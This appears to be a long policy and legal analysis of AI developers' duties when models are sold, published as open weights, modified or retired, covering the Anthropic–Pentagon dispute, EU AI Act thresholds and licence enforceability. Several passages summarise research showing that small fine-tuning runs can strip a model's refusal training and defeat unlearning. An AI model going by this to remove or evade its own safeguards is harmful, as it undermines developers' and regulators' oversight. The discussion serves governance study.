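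The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any military work and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. The excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describe the dispute as essentially contractual. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't decide the free-speech question.

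The courts were partly considering different kinds of influence. Lin's findings about access mean that Anthropic can't switch off a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit was also worried about refusals that Anthropic had trained into the weights. A customer can look for those before deployment. According to the California record, the standard commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem by getting the agency a suitable model. But no test can cover every situation in a war, so the D.C. Circuit's worry has some basis.

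The D.C. Circuit's reasoning creates a problem for safety policy. Once a customer is running the model, trained refusals are almost the only safeguard the developer still has in place. If those refusals count as a security risk, the safeguards that best survive a transfer are also the most likely to lose the developer a military contract.

#### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court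 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the label stands under one law, although Lin has struck it down under the other. It may not cover every use of Claude by a military contractor. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

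A rehearing might clear Anthropic's name without restoring its usage rules. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and both Anthropic and Lin accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A developer that wants Pentagon contracts will probably have to accept any use the law allows and let the military do the monitoring.

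## When the weights are published

If Lab A posts Model M's weights for anyone to download, it loses the same control over M as it would in a sale, but it has no single buyer with whom to negotiate safety terms. Lab A still owes its duties as M's provider in the EU and as a frontier developer in California and New York, whose laws don't appear to exempt developers that publish their weights. However, it can perform fewer of these duties after publication. Company B can download M for free and, as after a sale, owe none of the main duties.

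### A release that nobody can recall

A developer can't close a model once it has published the weights. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and when copies appeared on other sites in 2023, it sent takedown requests under American copyright law. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests, according to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025).

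Not everyone can run M as soon as its weights are published. A two-terabyte model needs expensive hardware to run and more to retrain, so for the largest models the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. They add that one such group can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version for people who lack the skill to do so themselves.

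Some published models also attract little interest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at how often people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even an unpopular release can't be reversed, because anyone who still has a copy can post it again.

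| Duty | What Lab A can do once M's weights are public |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Keep testing the original, and any altered versions it can find |
| Document and warn | Publish test results and warnings, without knowing who reads them |
| Report incidents | Report those it hears about from users, researchers or the press |
| Correct faults | Release a corrected version, which users may ignore |
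| Monitor use | Watch its own API only |
| Cut off users | Close accounts on its own API only |
| Prevent theft of the weights | Nothing, since anyone may take them |
| Withdraw the model | Delete its own download page |

Lab A can collect some indirect evidence about the copies it can't see. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar models offered through an API, on the theory that people misuse downloaded models in much the same ways. Lab A could also check the altered versions that people post publicly. Some developers hide a signal in the weights to recognise models built from theirs, but a skilled user can often remove the signal. None of these methods would reveal a copy that a criminal group runs in private.

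Documentation is easier to provide, but it tends to get lost as people adapt a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the page describing an adapted model was on average about half as long as the page for the model it came from. The wording of about 30% of adapted models' pages suggests that software wrote them. If Lab A's page warns that M gives unsafe medical advice, a clinic that downloads someone's adapted version may never see the warning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes fuller documentation backed by norms and licence terms, but concedes that this can't remove the risk without ways to detect misuse and enforce the rules.

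### Doing the safety work first

After publication, Lab A can count only on the safeguards in the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's refusal training. Some methods are meant to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken the best of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Before release, Lab A therefore has to do much of what an API would let it do later.

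Publishing the weights changes what Lab A has to test. If it offered M only through an API, it could test the product it would run, including the filters. Before publishing M, its testers have to retrain the model themselves to learn how capable others could make it. Researchers have done this by training open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then comparing the results with other open and closed models.

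A lab that publishes a model's weights also needs a wider margin of safety. Suppose M can help a novice make a chemical weapon, and Lab A has a filter that catches 99% of such requests. That might be enough if people can only use M through a monitored API. But if Lab A publishes the weights, the filter gives little protection, because anyone who downloads them can run M without it.

Lab A could release M in stages to find problems while it can still act on them. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

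Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be the most durable safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But a user can supply the missing information by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

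#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, used this method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when it announced the model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). They became public on 4 November.

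Moonshot had reason not to rely on refusals. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 set a new high for open-weight models, though it was well behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on a test built from 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

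The removal doubled the share of the hacking test that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, so Moonshot published a model that was much better at hacking than the one before. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding". The 81% is the score of the model as Moonshot released it. Somebody who retrained it on public hacking material might recover some of the lost ability, and only a test of a retrained version would show how much.

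### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts some providers that publish their models' weights from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from preparing separate documentation for companies that build on their models. Exempt providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

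Article 53 of the Act and the Commission's guidelines set these conditions:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it.
- The provider may not charge for the model, directly or by making people buy something else to get it. It may sell optional services such as technical support.

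A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it probably doesn't qualify.

Under the guidelines, a free licence may still forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and don't discriminate between users. A ban on designing weapons would presumably be allowed, but a general ban on sexual content, which several AI licences include, would be harder to justify on those grounds.

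The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, such as M, so Lab A would owe the full set of duties even if it published M under the most permissive licence available. It could try to persuade the Commission that M poses no systemic risk despite its size, but that would be difficult for a capable model that anyone can alter.

The exemption therefore lifts documentation duties that publishers can perform from less powerful models, on the grounds that publication already gives outsiders much of the same information. Providers of the most powerful open-weight models, by contrast, must keep tracking serious incidents without being able to see how people use the models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, takes this difficulty into account by encouraging these developers to concentrate on safeguards before release,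 clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. The paper adds that Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models, has reportedly committed to the code.

### Review by the US government

No general US rule requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict them yet. It also considered having an agency approve a model's licence before the developer released the weights.

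The government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats models planned for download differently from those planned for an API. There is a good case for treating them differently. If reviewers found a dangerous ability in M a week after Lab A launched it on an API, Lab A could add a filter the same day. If Lab A had published the weights instead, it could do little more than warn people.

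The framework may also miss many important models. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes download figures from a month after release, so the centre finished it after the weights were public. Evaluations like this can warn American users and officials about a foreign model, but they come too late to change it.

### What the licences require

Lab A would have to choose a licence for M. The common ones differ greatly in what they ask of users:

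| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when passing the model on | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Include the copyright notice and licence text | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence and notices; mark changed files | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent claim over the work |
| Llama 4 | Meta's acceptable use policy | Include the licence; display "Built with Llama" | Meta can end it for a breach; the user must then delete the model |
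| Gemma 3 (Google) | Google's prohibited use policy | Include the terms; bind recipients to the limits on use | Google can end it for a breach; the user must then delete the model |
| OpenRAIL-M, a "responsible AI" licence | A list attached to the licence | Include the licence; bind recipients to the limits on use | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent claim; the licensor may restrict use that breaks the terms |

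OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not arise over such a model, because its developer has given up any say over how the military uses it. Moonshot, by contrast, released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

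Google's Gemma terms and OpenRAIL-M reserve the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a developer can't switch off a downloaded copy. If B breaks the terms and Lab A orders it to delete M, Lab A has to trust B to comply or sue.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the largest providers of image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the marking feature. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee may then lose the right to use the system, but its copy will still produce unmarked content.

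### Whether the terms survive copying

A use restriction can only influence people who know about it. Three large studies have traced what happens to licences as models pass from one developer to the next and then into software.

Laufer and colleagues used the labels on Hugging Face, where developers can state a model's licence and name the "parent" model they adapted. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, the licence changed in 14.98%, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were from the Gemma, Llama and responsible-AI licences towards Apache and MIT. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of all changes followed that order. Some of these changes probably broke the parent's licence. Google's terms, for example, require anyone who passes on an adapted Gemma model to include a copy of those terms.

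The labels show only what developers declared. A model labelled "Apache" might still include Google's terms in another file. An unchanged label, found in 85% of pairs, also doesn't always mean that use restrictions were passed on, since an MIT-licensed parent has none to pass on to an MIT-licensed child.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced 9,112 popular models into the software that uses them. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that mentioned the models, checked that each program actually loaded the model, and identified the program's licence with a scanning tool. They found 362,424 links between a model and an application, and judged that 128,568 (35.5%) violated the model's licence. In 109,214 of these cases, a model with an AI-specific licence was used in an application with a permissive one such as MIT. Only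 0.4% of applications using such models kept a licence of the same type.

That 35.5% depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a violation. Under two older sets of rules, the rates were 3.2% and 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reply that these rules, designed for ordinary software, miss the special terms in AI licences. That is a fair point, but their own rules may overcount violations. A typical program contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. A developer who puts an MIT licence on such a program has licensed their own code, and hasn't clearly relicensed or even distributed the model. The audit looked for code that loads a model, so it didn't distinguish these programs from ones that include a copy of the weights.

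In the third study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether developers meet even the light conditions of permissive licences, which require them to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache or BSD), only 132 included both. The researchers then traced the models that included both into applications, and found the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

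The 94% is a share of those 2,104 links, not of all applications. The researchers searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so they would have missed a reworded notice. The licences they studied contain no use restrictions, so the result applies only indirectly to Lab A's problem. Still, if developers seldom keep a one-line copyright notice, they may not take more care with a long list of forbidden uses.

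None of these studies measures how often people use a model for something its licence forbids. To measure that, researchers would need to see what people do with their private copies, and they can't once the weights are published.

### Whether anyone can enforce them

Even if the terms reach B intact, Lab A may be unable to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley make the argument for American law roughly as follows:

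1. Ordinary open-source licences work because the developer owns the copyright in the code. Anyone who ignores the conditions has no permission to copy it, so the owner can sue even a stranger for infringement.
2. Copyright protects human expression, and doesn't protect purely functional material. An automated process sets a model's weights, nobody chooses the individual numbers, and their purpose is functional.
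3. Lab A therefore probably has no copyright in M's weights, and no permission to withhold from people who break its terms.
4. That leaves contract law, but if B gets M from someone who has removed the terms, B has agreed to nothing and isn't bound.
5. Even if B did agree, federal copyright law may override a contract claim that would in effect create a private copyright in something Congress left unprotected.

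The second step is the most open to challenge. Courts treat copying a compiled program as infringement, even though no human directly wrote its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. A developer could also argue that its choice of training data shaped the result. They compare that choice to instructing a commissioned artist, which the US Copyright Office doesn't treat as authorship when the artist is a machine. Their answers seem right under current doctrine, but the question is unsettled.

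Jewitt and colleagues give more weight to licences. They cite an American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated open-source licence conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 French case that ended in substantial damages. Both cases concerned software written by people, so they support the first step of the argument but not the second.

The fifth step is weaker against safety terms than against other restrictions. Henderson and Lemley think that courts will be most hostile to terms that forbid using a model to build a competitor. A court might well uphold a ban on impersonating real people, because it protects privacy rather than control over copying. Henderson and Lemley also accept that some terms could bind a user who actually agreed to them, especially in the federal circuits that are slower to override contracts. Lab A's case would be strongest against a company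 like B that clicked "accept" on Lab A's own download page, and weakest against an anonymous hacker who got a copy elsewhere.

Licence terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. A company's lawyers may insist on following them to avoid paying for a court case, even one the company would probably win. But Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.

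Henderson and Lemley don't think it is all bad that such terms may be unenforceable. Llama 3.2's terms forbade users to get around its safety measures and made no exception for researchers testing those measures in good faith, so the terms could deter useful work without stopping criminals. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to outlaw the harmful uses directly. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further and propose penalties for companies that include many unenforceable terms.

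### Should publishers answer for later use?

If licences don't control what people do with M, the law could instead hold Lab A liable for the harm. The main argument is that Lab A makes the last decision that affects every copy. It has M's test results and can foresee some of the misuse. If it never pays for any of the harm, it has too little reason to delay a release or spend more on filtering data. The person who misused M may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear "proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms", even though it opposes closing access to such models.

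The usual objection to making Lab A liable is that someone else chose to commit the crime, and Lab A had no way of supervising them. A better objection is that Lab A doesn't collect most of the benefits of publication. Suppose publishing M is worth $10 billion to hospitals, researchers and small companies and causes $1 billion of harm. If Lab A had to pay for all the harm and earned nothing from the downloads, it would keep M closed, and the public would lose a net benefit of $9 billion. But with no liability at all, Lab A might publish M even if the harm were $20 billion, twice the benefit. Nobody can estimate the benefit or the harm with much confidence.

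Publishers can also argue that M adds little risk if similar models are already available. This is often true of a single release, but every publisher can make the same argument, and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

#### A safe harbour

A liability safe harbour would be a compromise. Lab A would be immune from claims over a stranger's later misuse of M if it had met a set standard before release, such as testing retrained versions of M, removing hazardous training data and publishing the results. It would lose the immunity if it had hidden a bad result. This would reward safety work before release, when it does the most good, and Lab A would know its legal position before releasing the weights.

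The standard could quickly go out of date, developers would lobby to keep it low, and people harmed by a model that met it might get no compensation. In an ordinary negligence case, a court could at least ask what a careful developer would have done at the time.

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, proposed a narrower bargain. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients, if the developers publish documentation about the models. It would do little to protect Lab A if a criminal used a downloaded copy of M to attack a hospital's computers.

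#### Export controls

American export rules generally exempt information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but did not cover published weights. Lab A could have needed a licence to send M to a company in another country, but not to publish M's weights online. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

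Extending such controls to publication would close that gap, because Lab A would need the government's permission before it posted M. Officials could then act before publication, the one step that nobody can reverse. But a control on publication would raise a free-speech problem. A federal appeals court held in 2000, in a dispute over export controls on encryption software, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is an open question whether the amendment also protects weights, which nobody writes or reads.

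A larger practical problem is that an American rule would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only American developers needed permission, users who wanted open weights could switch to Chinese models, over which US officials have even less influence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that weights are more like encryption software, which spreads instantly, than like the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, and that closing access would push the problem into places where it is harder to see. It proposes controls on the chips that run the models. Several countries would have to approve a restriction before anyone could activate it, and the restriction would expire unless governments renewed it.

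## When someone modifies the model

A company that gets Model M's weights will often want to change them. Company B might fine-tune M on medical questions so that a clinic's patients can use it, and the fine-tuned model may behave differently from the one Lab A tested. Under EU law, B takes on a provider's duties for the changed model only if the change is big enough.

### The one-third test

The articles of the AI Act don't say when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, so the European Commission set out a test in its guidelines. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original.

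Lab A trained M with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so a third is 4 × 10^25. At six operations per parameter per token, B would reach that after training M on this much more data:

4 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 6.7 × 10^12 tokens

That is 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of what Lab A used. Fine-tuning M on 1 billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 books, takes 6 × 10^21 operations, about 6,700 times fewer than training it on 6.7 trillion tokens.

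If B doesn't know how much compute Lab A used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed figure. This is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

| Further training of M | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^25 | 100% |
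| 560 billion tokens (the substitute threshold) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8.3% |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 1.5% |
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 0.015% |

Oddly, B would become a provider 12 times sooner if Lab A kept M's training compute secret than if Lab A disclosed it.

For a model like M, B must also count the compute it spends generating private training data. If it has M write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. If B instead uses distillation, training a new, smaller model on M's answers, it doesn't have to count the compute that trained M. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), argue that the law should presume such a model has inherited the original's capabilities.

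If B passes the threshold, its documentation duties cover only its own changes. It must record them, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. But because M is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too. B must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the other duties for that class, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines don't limit these duties to B's changes, so B would probably have to assess the whole model.

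These duties would be heavy for a small firm. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A firm with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three quarters of that as a fine.

The European Commission set the threshold high to spare such firms. In its published answers to common questions, it says it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A spokesperson also pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the threshold, but expects more will as companies use more compute to modify models.

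The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so the Commission could treat a smaller change as significant. Its published answers allow less flexibility, describing modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third figure.

The Commission also considers control of the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who modified a model. If B fine-tunes M through Lab A's API, the training happens on Lab A's servers and Lab A keeps the modified weights. The Commission might therefore attribute the change to Lab A, in which case the modified version would be part of Lab A's own model.

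### What a small change can do

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new training data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which a small set of harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content can't catch such examples. One plausible explanation for the effect is that the model learns from these examples to answer every question helpfully, including questions it used to refuse.

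So B could accidentally weaken M's safeguards while building its medical assistant. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

Small changes can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these raised test scores more than training with five times the compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If B used 1% of M's training compute, B would reach 3% of the threshold.

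A compute test is therefore a poor way to detect lost safeguards. Teaching M a large new subject usually takes a lot of data, so the threshold may catch some of those changes, but undoing its refusals takes very little data because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A threshold a thousandth as high would still miss B's 1-billion-token job, and one low enough to catch it would cover a great many ordinary businesses.

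The test also misses changes that involve no training. B could remove a filter, rewrite M's standing instructions or let it search a database of pathogens. It could also let M work for longer on each question, which can improve the answers. The EU's compute threshold doesn't address computing power used this way, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). It may also be unclear whether B has changed the model or only the product around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces that uncertainty to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definitions influenced the EU's.

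B's fine-tuning could still count as a significant change in M's systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to foreseeable harm to public health and security, and a version of M that no longer refuses to help with weapons is more likely to cause such harm. But the Act also ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and the Commission won't take a model out of the systemic-risk class because its developer has added safeguards. By the same logic, removing safeguards would leave M's systemic risk unchanged. Counting the fine-tuning as a significant change fits the law's purpose better, though the guidelines don't expressly adopt that reading.

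### Below the threshold

Suppose B fine-tunes M on 1 billion tokens, and M's refusals weaken. Under the Commission's indicator, B isn't a provider. Lab A is M's provider, but it didn't make the change. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure the altered model complies, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). B still has duties for the product it builds, and these are stricter if the product is high-risk. But perhaps nobody has to test the altered model for the dangers that Lab A had to test for in the original.

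Lab A may never find out about B's changes, because the Act doesn't require B to report them, although the EU asks Lab A, in its documentation forms, for information about modified versions. The American state laws leave a similar gap, because this much fine-tuning probably wouldn't make B a frontier developer.

It is also unclear whether small changes count together toward the threshold. If B trains M further in five rounds of 10^25 operations each, the total passes the threshold but no single round does. The guidelines don't cover this case, and Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total. The test would be even harder to apply if five companies did one round each.

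According to Hacker and Holweg, a draft of the guidelines would also have made a modifier responsible if its work first pushed the combined compute past 10^25 operations. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and add 2 × 10^24, which is less than a third of the original compute. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, but by the Commission's indicator the company wouldn't be a provider and so wouldn't owe the systemic-risk duties.

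### Leaving it with Lab A

Orrick takes the silence to imply that the original provider stays responsible. This has some practical appeal because Lab A knows M best, and a safeguard it builds once can protect every version, whereas thousands of customers would each have to build their own. Hacker and Holweg use similar reasoning to justify regulating original developers in general, but they don't think it works for fine-tuning, because the original developer often won't know about the change and may have no right to know. For example, B's medical data may be confidential.

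The guidelines support a narrower version of this answer. The Commission set the one-third threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. That suggests Lab A should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general. Before release, it could retrain M itself, as it would before publishing the weights, and leave a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a "buffer".

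It would be reasonable to hold Lab A responsible for that preparation. Holding it responsible for every altered copy would be much harsher. Williams and colleagues warn that strict duties could lead developers to forbid modification or monitor their customers too closely. Neither measure would help with copies that people had already downloaded.

### Whoever puts their name on it

Another answer is that B becomes responsible if it sells the modified model under its own name. Orrick finds support for this in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Hacker and Holweg would apply the rule even to an unmodified model, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. They reason that a company that uses its reputation to win users' trust should take responsibility for the product.

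The rule would be easy to apply but easy to avoid. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a firm called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it names its model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it uses an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". B could therefore weaken M's safeguards and escape the rule by giving the model an invented name. A clinic that put its own name on an unaltered copy of M, however, could owe a provider's duties without having added any risk.

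### Reports under a contract

Lab A could write the missing duties into its licence. Orrick suggests requiring the customer to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, allow audits, and cover any fine that its own breach causes. The licence could also limit the kinds of fine-tuning allowed, or state that a customer who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. The last term might help settle a dispute between Labs A and B, but it wouldn't bind the Commission.

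Contracts suit a model with a few hundred known business customers, but they are much weaker for published weights, because licence terms often get lost as people copy and adapt a model. The developer of a smaller model could also lose its open-source exemption by requiring users to report each change, because that duty might count as a restriction on modifying the model. M doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway, so Lab A could ask for reports even if it published the weights, though it couldn't expect many.

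B also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, so a useful clause would require B to repeat specified safety tests after each round of fine-tuning and send Lab A the results.

### Testing the changed model

Regulators could measure how a modification changed the model instead of counting the computing operations used to make it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two methods. One compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The other uses proxies, such as the compute and data used for the change. The study was one of six that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection external scientific reports inform implementation EU AI Act* (2025), so the Commission knew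 of the alternative when it chose compute.

Testing would catch B's weakened version of M if the tests covered refusals as well as abilities. But it is difficult to get a result reliable enough to decide a company's legal status. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the choice of test, or of the evaluator marking the answers, could change whether fine-tuning appeared to have made a model less safe. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automated evaluators couldn't judge reliably.

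B might therefore pass a test, repeat the same training, and then fail. Running standard tests several times would reduce this problem. Testing may not take much computing. For fine-tuning methods like those in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a full audit takes minutes to hours, although a model of M's size would presumably need longer. B would have to test again whenever it retrained M, because results for one version don't apply to the next.

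A bigger drawback is that every modifier would have to run the tests to learn whether the law applied to it, which is the burden the Commission wanted to avoid. With a compute threshold, most firms can easily see that they are far below it.

### Regulating modifiers directly

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a check they call "consequence scanning". B would consider what could go wrong because of its change. If it found a major new risk, it would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Lab A would test the base model, and B would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms.

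The check would catch a company that knowingly trains M on dangerous material, but it might well miss the medical assistant, since nothing about B's data looks risky. B would have to test the model's refusals to discover the problem.

Williams and colleagues propose a different trigger, which would apply only if the original model was already regulated. B would have duties if it knowingly or intentionally altered the safeguards significantly, or had other reason to believe its change could create an unacceptable risk. It would have to register with the authorities, then show that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it. Heavy use of compute could be one warning sign, and they suggest setting the level at 10% of the compute threshold for regulating the original model. In the EU, that would be 10^24 operations, or training M on about 170 billion tokens.

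This proposal also depends on what B knows, so it too could miss accidental damage. Lab A could fix much of this by supplying M with a clear warning that fine-tuning may weaken its refusals and a short set of tests to check them. A company that ignored the warning would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a problem. Even a small firm could easily run the tests, and if the refusals were intact, it would only need to keep the results.

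Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance, require original developers to plan for modification, and regulate modifiers only if serious harm continued. In March 2025 they found few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. The argument for waiting is weaker for published models as capable as M, because regulators couldn't recall the altered copies once harm appeared. Registration wouldn't stop someone who removed M's safeguards on purpose, but it would give regulators a breach to act on if they identified that person before anyone was hurt.

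## When a model is retired

Lab A will eventually stop offering Model M, probably because the old model uses hardware that a newer one needs. The AI statutes contain hardly any rules for this stage, so Lab A has to work out most of its remaining duties from rules about models still on the market.

### Steps in a retirement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how the company retires its models. A "legacy" model no longer gets updates, a "deprecated" one still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" one fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. For example, it announced Claude Opus 4's retirement on 14 April 2026 and retired the model on 15 June.

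Those dates cover only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own date for withdrawing a Claude model from Bedrock, and Google does the same for one of its services. If Lab A had similar terms, M could stay on sale in Europe for months after Lab A closed its own API, with Lab A still its provider.

| Step | What changes | What Lab A should still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of retirement | Customers start moving to another model | Everything it did before |
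| End of public access | Lab A's customers can't use M | Guard the weights, keep records and evidence, investigate past incidents, warn anyone running a copy |
| Limited access | Selected users can still use M | All of the above, and monitor those users |
| Removal from a download site | New users must find M elsewhere | Keep records and evidence, investigate past incidents, warn users |
| Storage of the weights | Nobody at Lab A runs M | Guard the weights, keep records and evidence, investigate past incidents, warn anyone running a copy |
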